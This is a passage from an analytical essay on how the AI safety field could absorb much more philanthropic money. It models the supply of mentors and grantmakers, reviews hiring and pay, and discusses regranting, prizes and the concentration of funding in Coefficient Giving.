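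On the policy side, the people MATS interviewed saw many technically strong candidates who did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a rule gets made. They thought people learn most of this by working in government and that reading is no substitute.

### Do employers set the bar too high?

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why organisations with money and hundreds of well-qualified applicants create so few jobs if they really believe that the next five or ten years are decisive. Nick pointed out that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the Covid pandemic hired aggressively and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. When an organisation won't hire this way, rejected applicants may conclude that it already has enough staff.

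Conor Barnes, who manages the job board at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, replied that many applicants have great credentials but don't fit, because the roles need particular skills and a lot of background knowledge. Barnes added that a cause can need more people while its organisations lack the management capacity to take them on. Nick answered that funders should then spend more on middle management, onboarding and training.

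That answer seems right, and it is a better argument than the comparison with Covid. The technology companies already had thousands of managers, and many of these companies laid off large numbers of people in 2022 and 2023. Taking on five beginners at a ten-person nonprofit changes how its senior staff spend their time.

The applicants have a stronger case about how organisations choose among plausible candidates. MATS found in its selection data that scores on a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weakness is a statistical artefact, because only admitted people get ratings and most of them scored well. A test can therefore be good at screening out weak applicants and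 still be useless for ranking strong ones. But if the ranking near the cut-off is mostly noise, a fellowship is turning away many people who are about as good as those it admits.

SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between an acceptance and a rejection can be small. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a 2023 post by an employer in the field, already reported far more candidates above a reasonable bar than the organisation could hire. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) suggests that fellowships should refer the promising applicants they reject ("near misses") to one another, because discouraged applicants may leave the field.

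*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) has evidence for both sides, from interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation had 670 applications for one post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified at first sight. But another organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, and a recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the jobs on their own CVs. Some fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't explain all the rejections.

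A cheap experiment could show how much the admission standard matters. MATS had about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. A funder could pay for 30 extra places, fill them by lottery from a list like that, and compare mentors' ratings of those fellows with their ratings of the fellows admitted normally, without telling the mentors who was in which group. If the ratings were close, the fellowship could expand a good deal without much loss of quality, as long as it could find enough mentors.

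### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Suppose the field has 100 mentors. Each trains two people a year, half of those people can themselves mentor three years later, and nobody leaves. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then:

M(t) = M(t−1) + ½ × 2 × M(t−3)

The number stays at 100 for years 0 to 2, because nobody has finished training. It then reaches 200, 300, 400 and 600 in years 3 to 6. Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

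| Assumptions (illustrative) | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people per mentor, three years' training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| Two people, two years | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Two people, one year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Four people, three years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 1,300 |
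| Four people, three years, but only a quarter become mentors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |

Shortening training helps most. Cutting it from three years to two gives as many mentors in year 6 as doubling the number of people each mentor takes from two to four. The doubling adds no mentors if the extra load halves the share of trainees who learn to mentor, and MATS's interviewees worried about this kind of loss in quality.

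Nobody who starts training now will become a mentor before year 3 unless the training gets shorter. A funder who expects transformative AI in three years should therefore treat the number of mentors as nearly fixed, apart from people they can recruit from elsewhere. If mentors take four people each instead of two, they train 1,200 people in the first three years instead of 600, so the larger load can increase the number of researchers long before it adds mentors.

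Training researchers quickly makes up for the mentors' time it uses. Suppose each trainee takes up a tenth of a mentor's working year, and afterwards does half as much useful work as the mentor would. If the trainee then needs no supervision, they make up for the lost time in about ten weeks. If they still need a day of someone's time each week, it takes about four months. On these numbers, even a funder with a two-year horizon could want to fund more training.

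The assumption that each mentor trains two people a year is roughly realistic. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, 57 mentors took 98 fellows that summer, and its *Summer 2026* page gives 100 mentors for 120 fellows. A mentor who took part in several rounds a year would train more. MATS also had 115 applications from prospective mentors in summer 2025, about twice the number who mentored, so it could probably have added many more mentors at once by accepting less experienced ones.

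One year of training could also be enough for some kinds of mentoring. SPAR typically accepts mentors with at least as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so a beginner can become a mentor fairly quickly. But guiding a short project requires less experience than supervising an employee or deciding what a team should study, and three years may be too little training for those tasks.

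The model also helps explain how fellowships can have enough mentors while employers have too few. A fellow takes up a mentor's time for three months, but an inexperienced employee can take it up for years. If everyone in the model needs supervision throughout three years of training, the original 100 mentors have 600 trainees by year 2, or six each, compared with 1.2 fellows per mentor at MATS this summer.

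If each mentor can supervise six staff, the number of mentors sets a rough limit on spending. At the assumed cost of $300,000 per person, a mentor and six staff cost $2.1 million a year. AI safety would need about 880 such teams to spend $1.85 billion a year, which is what it would get from 5% of the expected $37 billion. A field that begins with 100 mentors would pass 880 in year 7, and one that begins with 300 would pass it in year 4. The true starting number is uncertain and depends on what counts as a mentor, but the field looks unlikely to absorb several billion dollars quickly through ordinary hiring.

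### Experienced people from other fields

AI safety could skip much of the training by hiring people who already have the skills. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, tried to count one such group, the staff of IT consultancies who could do machine-learning research. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which together employed about 3.27 million people. Their strict definition required, for example, the ability to train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why a training run had gone wrong.

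Two reviewers labelled 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand. Schons and colleagues used these labels to measure the accuracy of three keyword searches and three AI models used to assess CVs, then combined the six sets of results in a statistical model. For the largest companies they had only keyword counts, so they simulated the individual profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

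The real uncertainty is probably wider than that. In the labelled sample, the combined method wrongly accepted about 7% of the unqualified people. The same error rate among 3.27 million employees would produce some 240,000 false positives, about 200 for every real expert. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of experts that Schons and colleagues assumed at the start, which ranged from 10% of staff at small firms to 0.1% at the largest. The method can also miss many people. It found nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, a number they call implausibly low.

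A practical test gives firmer evidence that some consultancies can do the work. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, including many that weren't among the 403. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in which they had to extend an existing codebase with a method for making a model "unlearn" selected knowledge. Three scored above 90%, two more earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Their prices ran from $45 to $350 an hour, though two did the trial for free.

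Even the very capable consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcomes and take responsibility for the research direction. They can supply people to run experiments, but they need the same senior people as everyone else. At $200 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, hiring all 1,121 consultants would cost about $400 million a year. If one senior researcher could direct ten consultants, the field would need about 110 such researchers, more than the total number of mentors at MATS this summer. Many of the consultants would also be unavailable, since the smaller firms had little spare capacity and the larger ones wanted big contracts.

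Experienced managers and officials could relieve the shortage of senior people more directly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 career changers who found the move unusually complicated. They had an average of 15 years' experience, and several people in the wider group had left stable, well-paid jobs. One went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. Interviewers asked about AI safety events and programmes, which outsiders had no reason to know about. Seven eventually felt unable to keep trying.

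Some of these rejections look hard to justify. One commenter on the article, who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI work. Yet the policy interviewees at MATS named direct government experience as the main thing candidates lacked. The career changers were self-selected, and many had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, so they may be more frustrated than average. Still, a funder with short timelines should probably spend more on bringing in people like them than on another fellowship for students. They need to learn about AI, but many already know how to run a team or deal with a ministry, which takes much longer to learn.

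### Paying more

AI companies pay far more than most nonprofits. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that a new hire on a leading AI company's safety team might have received about $370,000 a year a couple of years earlier, and guessed that mid-level and senior staff now make over $1 million. Among safety nonprofits, METR pays upwards of $300,000 for most roles, according to Kidd, while research scientists at FAR.AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Nonprofits also can't offer shares. Kidd gave some of these figures from memory and had no private data on pay at the companies.

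With enough money, nonprofits could match many of these salaries, but each extra person can cost much more than their salary. Suppose an organisation employs 20 researchers at $300,000 and has to offer $500,000 to attract four more. If it pays everyone the same, it spends $4 million on raises and $2 million on the new salaries, so each new researcher costs $1.5 million a year. The raises may stop some existing staff from leaving, but they don't add any research hours.

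Some of the recruits would also come from safety teams at AI companies, which only moves them from one safety job to another. Many people also move in the other direction. More than 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's safety fellowship joined the company full-time. Philanthropists who pay for training should expect companies to hire a large share of the graduates. The training is still useful if those graduates do safety research at the companies, but it doesn't give nonprofits the supervisors they need.

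Nick asked why some nonprofits pay a few senior people very well (one salary was reportedly $600,000) when they could pay a little less and hire several more researchers. One possible reason is that supervisors are scarce. If an organisation can't use more juniors without another senior researcher, it gains little by saving $100,000 on the senior salary, and it would lose a whole team's work if that person left for a company. Higher pay therefore makes most sense for people who can supervise, and for outsiders who would otherwise never consider the field.

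### Research managers

A large part of supervision doesn't require a leading researcher. Someone else can check on progress, notice when a project is stuck, help with writing and deal with conflicts, while the mentor focuses on the research questions. MATS already gives its fellows research managers as well as mentors, and Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that Google also separates research management from people management.

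If a manager took over half of a mentor's supervision, the mentor could take four people instead of two in the same time. If quality didn't fall, the model would have 1,300 mentors in year 6 instead of 600. More people could also start work straight away, which matters more to a funder in a hurry.

Good research managers are also hard to find. Kidd said that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want them more than any other type of hire, and that they are difficult to recruit because they need both research experience and skill with people. The research requirement may be looser than it sounds, since a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Universities and technology companies employ many people who have run research teams without leading the research, and AI safety organisations could recruit more of them. This is probably the cheapest way to get more supervision from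 the current mentors, even if the first hires need several months to learn the subject.

### AI tools

AI agents can already do much of the coding and experimental work that organisations used to give junior researchers, so spending on computing might replace some of the staff the field can't find. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly expected the tools to make experienced staff more valuable, though. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed within three years. Senior engineers noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted the bad design and built on it until someone had to rewrite the whole thing.

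The interviewees expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for juniors who carry out technical work. There would be more demand for strategic judgement, skill at directing AI systems, and "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and keep a project to a sensible size. On this view, AI tools reduce the need for juniors, who are already plentiful, and may worsen the shortage of seniors, since somebody has to check everything the agents produce.

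Kidd partly agreed, but told Cognitive Revolution that young people may have an advantage with tools that nobody has used for long. Kidd also described a much more ambitious plan, which seemed to be the field's main strategy, judging by where money and people went. Researchers would build an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than AI capabilities, then have many copies of it do work that would take humans decades. In that case, AI would replace the scarce senior labour too. Sceptics reply that any system able to do this would already be dangerous, or that it would lack the kind of judgement alignment research takes.

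The disagreement is mainly about whether AI systems can decide which research is worth doing and recognise when a result is wrong. Schons and colleagues gave their three-day trial to agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all 16 attempts scored between 30% and 40%, well below the pass mark. But those models date from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable, so the result shows little about what agents can do now. The interviews are also a year old. Running a well-specified experiment was always likely to be automated sooner than choosing one, so the interviewees' view is the better guide to the next year or so but a poor guide to anything much later.

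Even if human judgement stays essential, AI tools could let the field use more money. If each mentor directed $2 million worth of agents a year as well as six staff, spending $1.85 billion would take about 450 mentors instead of 880. This works only if mentors can still tell good results from bad ones, and if checking the agents' work leaves them enough time for their staff.

An organisation that replaces its junior researchers with AI agents may have nobody to promote in five years, though this matters much less to a funder with a three-year deadline.

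## How much money a small number of grantmakers can place

AI safety nonprofits usually depend on grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants, for the money to hire a supervisor or rent computers. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time as grantmakers in AI safety. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would bring the number to 70–90.

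### Passive and active grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means judging proposals that arrive. The grantmaker reads the proposal, talks to the applicant and to people who have worked with them, and considers whether the project would lower the risk from AI and whether this team could carry it out. Often the grantmaker then changes the plan, for example by asking for more money for one part and less for another, or by making the second half of the money depend on a milestone. Finally, they write a recommendation for senior colleagues.

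Approval at this point is only conditional. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator next introduces the applicant to a separate grants team, which collects the necessary details and checks for legal restrictions. Coefficient Giving then formally recommends the grant to one of its funding partners.

Active grantmaking means identifying a gap in the field and recruiting people to fill it, so the work starts much earlier than in passive grantmaking. The grantmaker has to sketch an organisation, find someone able to run it and persuade them to leave their job. One gap on Coefficient Giving's list is an AI company scorecard that outsiders would trust. Once a founder agrees, the grantmaker still has to do most of the work of passive grantmaking.

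Finding founders for new organisations takes far more grantmaker time per dollar at first. As an invented example, suppose that renewing a grant to a well-known organisation takes 100 hours and places $30 million, or $300,000 an hour. A founder search takes 500 hours, succeeds half the time, and leads to a first grant of $2 million. That is $2,000 an hour, 150 times less. If the new organisation later receives a $30 million renewal, the average over both grants rises to about $29,000 an hour. Some real grantees have grown in this way. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, then a student side project. The first MATS cohort had five fellows.

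Grantmakers also advise grantees, introduce people and write internal memos on strategy. Hazell guessed that this work took up a third of the job.

### How many people $3.7 billion would need

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote in May 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. His post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving.

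If AI safety received 10% of the expected $37 billion a year, grantmakers would have to place $3.7 billion a year. That would take about 123 grantmakers placing $30 million each, or 37 placing $100 million each, in addition to those who place today's money.

Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, counted 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams in November (*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, 2026). The teams expect to place about $1 billion this year, an average of $23 million per person. That average includes managers and people who joined during the year, so it fits Muehlhauser's lower figure fairly well. One grantmaker could place $100 million through a few very large renewals, but that figure would be a poor basis for planning.

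| Share of $37bn going to AI safety | Per year | Grantmakers at $23m each | At $30m each | At $100m each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.85bn | about 80 | 62 | 19 |
| 10% | $3.7bn | about 160 | 123 | 37 |
| 30% | $11.1bn | about 480 | 370 | 111 |

Hazell's rough count from archived staff lists suggests that Coefficient Giving's programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26–36% a year. If the whole field started with 45 grantmakers and grew at that rate, it would need four to six years to add 123. A funder with a three-year horizon needs the field to hire much faster or each grantmaker to place more money.

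*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a larger inflow, with $6.84 billion a year available for AI safety from 2028. Placing that much would take 228 grantmakers at $30 million each. In the model, the field responsibly uses only $0.92 billion in 2028, and a backlog of about $20 billion builds up by 2032. That backlog is probably too large, because the model starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, about half of what Manifund counts for Coefficient Giving alone that year.

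### Are grantmakers the binding limit?

Muehlhauser wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have placed usually go unspent for another year. The organisation often hires fewer people than it wanted in a round. It also closed a call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time searching for founders. Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding wait too long or be rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

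The best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which tripled its headcount in about a year. Its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025, and its staff judged that impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been scarce, the extra grants should have been worse. But the staff were judging their own recent decisions, and a funder that decides to spend more tends to raise its headcount and budget together. Muehlhauser and Hazell were also trying to persuade people to become grantmakers.

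The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubted that the money had to sit unspent. He named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He pointed out that SFF recruits part-time judges who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it does harm and SFF should stop.

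Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may want funders other than Coefficient Giving. It may be able to use more money, but only in ways that fall below Coefficient Giving's funding bar. It may have gained room for more funding since its last grant, or it may be waiting for a renewal. Only the last two reasons are about staff time. More grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would not help in the first two cases, because the organisation needs a different donor or one with a lower bar.

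Alexander's examples show that a funder could grant some money with very little work, though not how much. Five grants of $10 million come to $50 million, or 1.4% of $3.7 billion. To place the rest in grants of the same size, a funder would need several hundred more recipients.

Marcus Abramovitch, who leads a small fund on Manifund's platform, reasoned that with about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker has 28 workers to cover on average, or about three organisations of ten people each. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. Abramovitch thought a capable grantmaker could handle far more, especially since renewals should be quick.

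A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. Active grantmaking brings such people in. Renewals can also involve real work. For example, a grantmaker worked with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent information security problems, and Heron then built programmes around it. Abramovitch accepted that recruiting people takes longer but wasn't convinced by the rest. If good projects are scarcer than money, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

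The figure of 28 is less damaging than it looks, because Muehlhauser's figure covers commitments, not current spending. At the assumed cost of $300,000 a year per worker, $30 million pays for 100 person-years. If the grants run for three years, that is 33 people at a time, which is close to Abramovitch's ratio.

Aaron Scher asked what evidence would show that a funder needs more grantmakers. A funder with plenty of money and many strong applicants can approve most of them with few staff. If money is plentiful but strong applicants are few, as Scher thought was the case in AI safety, extra grantmakers help only if they can create good applicants. Scher expected this to be very hard and wanted evidence that it works before joining such an effort.

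How much money a few grantmakers can place is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, and there is little public evidence on it. Muehlhauser reports strong success, much of it with founders from outside Coefficient Giving's existing network. MATS and other organisations grew from small early grants, but successes alone can't show how often a search for a founder fails. A funder could publish how many searches it began in a year, how many produced a founder, and how many of the new organisations it would still fund two years later.

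Coefficient Giving's hiring standards may be part of the problem. Its job advertisement said it had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but more than 1,500 eventually did, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser said the organisation won't hire below a certain standard because managers' time is scarce, although four people hired during or soon after their studies had moved a lot of money within 18 months.

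If a manager who places $60 million a year spends a tenth of their time supervising a weaker recruit who places only $15 million, total grants still rise by $9 million. Judged only by the amount granted, Coefficient Giving should hire many more people. A high hiring standard makes sense only if weaker grantmakers would choose noticeably worse projects, or if each recruit takes up much more of a manager's time than this.

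### Would less thorough investigation be enough?

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of rigour before hiring more people. Hazell replied that, as far as one person could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

How thorough a grantmaker should be depends on how many proposals are waiting and how much harm a bad grant does. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,600 hours a year for investigations, and 60% of proposals are good. After a thorough investigation, which takes 100 hours, the grantmaker approves 95% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. After a short one, which takes 40 hours, they approve 90% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

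| Illustrative year | Proposals investigated | Good grants | Bad grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough investigations | 16 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| Short investigations | 40 | 21.6 | 4.0 |

Short investigations produce more than twice as many good grants as thorough ones do. Thorough investigations are better only if a bad grant does at least 3.7 times as much harm as a good grant does good. Most failed research projects only waste money, which matters little to a funder who can't spend it all. A few grants could do serious damage, for example by speeding up dangerous AI capabilities or discrediting the field with a government, and a funder could still investigate those thoroughly.

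If only 16 proposals arrive, the grantmaker has time to investigate all of them thoroughly, so a shorter process frees hours without adding any good grants. The grantmaker could spend those hours searching for founders, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving says it wants.

### Coefficient Giving's faster process

By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had changed much of its grantmaking procedure. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of that work, reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Investigations are shorter, and staff have removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar.

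One example it cites is a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July, set up an institute. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with developers of advanced AI models.

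Tsimerman was an unusually easy applicant to assess. A Fields Medal removes any doubt about mathematical ability, which might otherwise take weeks of reference calls to check, but it isn't evidence that someone can run an institute. Tsimerman has also taken leave from Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and a short investigation may not settle how a scientific director will divide their time. Professors usually have to arrange leave and teaching cover well ahead, so the 12 days will probably be a small part of the time between the first conversation and any useful work.

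Still, these changes are good evidence that the limit came partly from the organisation's choice of procedure, not only from a shortage of people. Two managers led the project to speed up grantmaking in the spring, and within months every existing grantmaker could get through more grants without new training. If the same changes had come in 2024, some of the proposals that Hazell saw waiting would presumably have been answered.

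The size of the effect is much harder to determine, because Coefficient Giving was also hiring and its grants became far bigger. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One of them, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is larger than everything Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025. Large grants let each grantmaker place more money, because legal and administrative work depends far more on the number of grants than on their size. But they also concentrate risk, since a single misjudgement can now waste $160 million.

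No one has shown that the quality of decisions held up when investigations got shorter, either. Coefficient Giving could check this with little extra work by choosing a tenth of its quickly approved grants at random and giving each the old, longer investigation after the money has gone out. If the second investigator would have rejected very few of them, the longer investigations had added little. If they would have rejected a quarter, the organisation could decide whether the time saved was worth making those grants.

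Coefficient Giving still says that limited staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. This is plausible for active grantmaking, where finding a founder takes most of the hours and approval was never the slowest step. It is now trying to shorten the search as well. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for founders, supported by talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Promising founders submit a proposal, pitch to staff in a short meeting, and get a quick decision. Available funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

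To keep the workload manageable, Coefficient Giving will use software to automatically discard submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Staff don't expect to reply to all the rest. The filter takes almost no staff time per applicant, but it may discard an application from a promising founder who used a chatbot to polish their English.

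### Part-time judges

Funders already differ widely in how much money they place per member of staff. The table uses Manifund's estimates for 2026, which count operations and communications staff as well as grantmakers:

| Funder | Expected grants for AI safety in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | 75 | $13m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | 18 | $11m |
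| Astralis Foundation | $100m | 12 | $8m |
| SFF | $64m | 10, plus 12 part-time judges | $6m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40m | 1 | $40m |
| Manifund | $8m | 2 | $4m |

The 13 funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in total with 140 staff, or $13 million per staff member. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another. At that rate, giving an extra $3.7 billion would take 280 more people. The one-person fund shows that one person can place $40 million a year almost alone, at least when they focus on urgent gaps and can rely on what larger funders have already learned.

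SFF's part-time judges, whom it calls recommenders, use a procedure called the S-Process. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains that each judge draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much they would value the next dollar at each level of funding. One judge might value the first $200,000 for a small research group very highly and the next $500,000 hardly at all. The judges then take turns giving money to whichever applicant they value most at that point. The curves account for diminishing returns, which a yes or no to a fixed budget can't do.

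In 2026, SFF's 12 judges recommended $63 million for 115 grants. If each worked for one or two months, as Alexander described, they spent one or two person-years in total and recommended roughly $32–63 million per person-year. Part-time judges can therefore place about as much money per year of work as Muehlhauser's new recruits, while keeping their other jobs. SFF's figure in the table is much lower because it includes the permanent staff needed to run the process.

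But more than five months passed between the application deadline on 22 April and the recommendations on 30 September. The chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds acknowledged that there had been confusion, delays and a backlash from some judges, and that some applicants never got the grants the judges had recommended. Muehlhauser worried that part-time judges, who had less time and context, might not have known things that made Coefficient Giving pessimistic about some grantees. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why it passed on each applicant. Confidentiality would limit how much it could share.

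Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026, offers a version of the S-Process to many donors at once. When several donors want to support the same applicant, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The platform charges donors up to 5% on top of their grants, including 2% for the judges, according to *Lightcone Commons*. It expects to place about $45 million in its first round, using 15 judges who would share up to $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. It hopes to run a round every month, which would total $540 million a year if every round were that size. But the first round drew on applications that had built up elsewhere, and it's not clear that 15 busy people would judge a round every month.

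### Regranting and small grants

Regranting means giving a trusted person a budget and letting them choose grants alone. This saves the time committees spend reaching agreement. SFF has about 40 people who can each approve $400,000–500,000 outside its main rounds. Manifund's regrantors can get money to a project within days. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety, answers grant requests of up to $20,000 in five days on average.

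Regranting programmes don't place much money. By November 2026, Manifund had granted $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, an average of $42,000 each. Placing $3.7 billion at that average would take about 88,000 grants. Funders could give regrantors far larger budgets, but a regrantor with $20 million would soon need to investigate grants much as Coefficient Giving does.

Independent decisions also make it easier for a harmful project to get funded. If 20 regrantors independently review the same harmful proposal and each has a 5% chance of approving it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Letting any regrantor object before payment would reduce this risk but slow grants somewhat.

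Small grants are more valuable for finding people than for placing large sums. Someone's work on a $20,000 grant, if it goes well, gives later funders better evidence than an interview could. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that many small projects fall below the established funders' thresholds, and that applicants waste time answering the same questions on five slightly different forms. It proposes a public database of funding opportunities to fix this. In the project's first round, 33 of 581 applicants shared $1 million. The database would save every funder some work, although applicants may be less frank about their weaknesses when anyone can read their answers.

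### Prizes

A funder can offer a prize for a result and pay whoever achieves it, without having to predict which team will succeed. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies to find security problems before a model's release. A small fund for research on corrigibility (keeping AI systems open to correction by people) has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

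Prizes can attract much more effort than they pay for. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million. But no team won until 2004, eight years after the prize was announced in 1996. A prize also pays nothing until someone wins, so it suits companies and people with savings better than researchers who need a salary.

Prize rules are also hard to write for much of AI safety. It is easy to check whether inspectors have visited an AI company, but nobody can yet specify a test that shows a very capable model will behave well in every situation. If a prize relied on an imperfect test, some teams would pass it without solving the underlying problem. Prizes for finished work don't require a test written in advance. Somebody still has to judge the work, but that probably involves less guesswork than judging a plan.

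### Separating the project from the applicant

A grant applicant ordinarily has to spot a gap, design a project and show that they can run it. Few people are good at all three. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates these tasks in its Launch Sequence, an open call for projects that prepare the world for advanced AI. People can propose projects they don't intend to lead. The institute pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes, develops it into a plan, introduces the author to funders and helps look for someone to run the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to find and describe neglected problems.

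When others have already examined a plan, the grantmaker mainly has to judge whether a particular person can carry it out. In the earlier example, if outside specialists did 200 of the 500 hours in a founder search, the same grantmaker could run two-thirds more searches. Splitting the work this way also lets a government official or a busy scientist contribute something useful in a week.

The main difficulty is finding someone who wants to run another person's project. Buhl, who has worked on starting new organisations, found that starting one yourself is usually more effective than getting others to start a couple. A vision is hard to convey, and the people talented enough to carry it out are mostly busy with something just as good. Founders will also need to change the plan once they start, and the person who designed it may understand best which parts matter. Having one person design a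 project and another run it therefore looks most promising for well-defined projects, such as building monitoring software, and least promising for a new research group whose value depends on its leader's judgement.

### When one funder's judgement shapes the field

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of the money that the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. When it rejects a kind of work, few other funders can replace the grant. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. He also noted that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on digital sentience. Each of these decisions may have been right, but nobody knows which approach to AI safety will matter. Applicants also have a reason to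 propose whatever the largest funder already likes.

More independent funders would mean that fewer good projects go unfunded. If one funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, adding a second with the same error rate and independent judgement would reduce the share rejected by both to 9%. In practice the benefit is smaller because grantmakers read the same essays and ask one another for advice. Adding funders also leads to more bad grants, by the same arithmetic that applies to regrantors. Coefficient Giving has said it is glad to have more independent advisers in the field.

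More donors doesn't always mean more people choosing grants. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, but the same staff chose the grants. In SFF's 2026 round, by contrast, Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, provided $29 million of the $63 million, and SFF's own judges recommended where it should go. The SFF arrangement protects the field better against one organisation's blind spots, but less well against Moskovitz losing interest.

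A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving can use existing records, legal staff and experienced colleagues, so they will probably place more money in their first year than someone working alone. If speed were all that mattered, most new grantmakers should go there. But a donor who believes Coefficient Giving systematically overlooks some kind of work has a good reason to pay for an independent grantmaker instead, even one who places only half as much.

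The new AI fortunes will bring other funders but will also make AI safety funding depend on AI share prices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if those prices fall, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would shrink too. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation could become the second-largest funder this year, with perhaps $250 million for what it calls AI resilience, but that programme has only three publicly named staff, and AI safety groups have no way to apply.

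## How long it takes to build an organisation that can use the money

Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's $160 million grant six weeks after a first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff two years after its launch. So when a funder moves quickly, most of the lead time comes after the decision, while the recipient hires people and learns to manage them.

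The amount of that time that money can save depends on what the founders already have. The AI safety organisations that started fastest took over existing teams or had government backing. A founder who starts alone with the same budget would probably take much longer to produce a first result.

### From a founder to a first result

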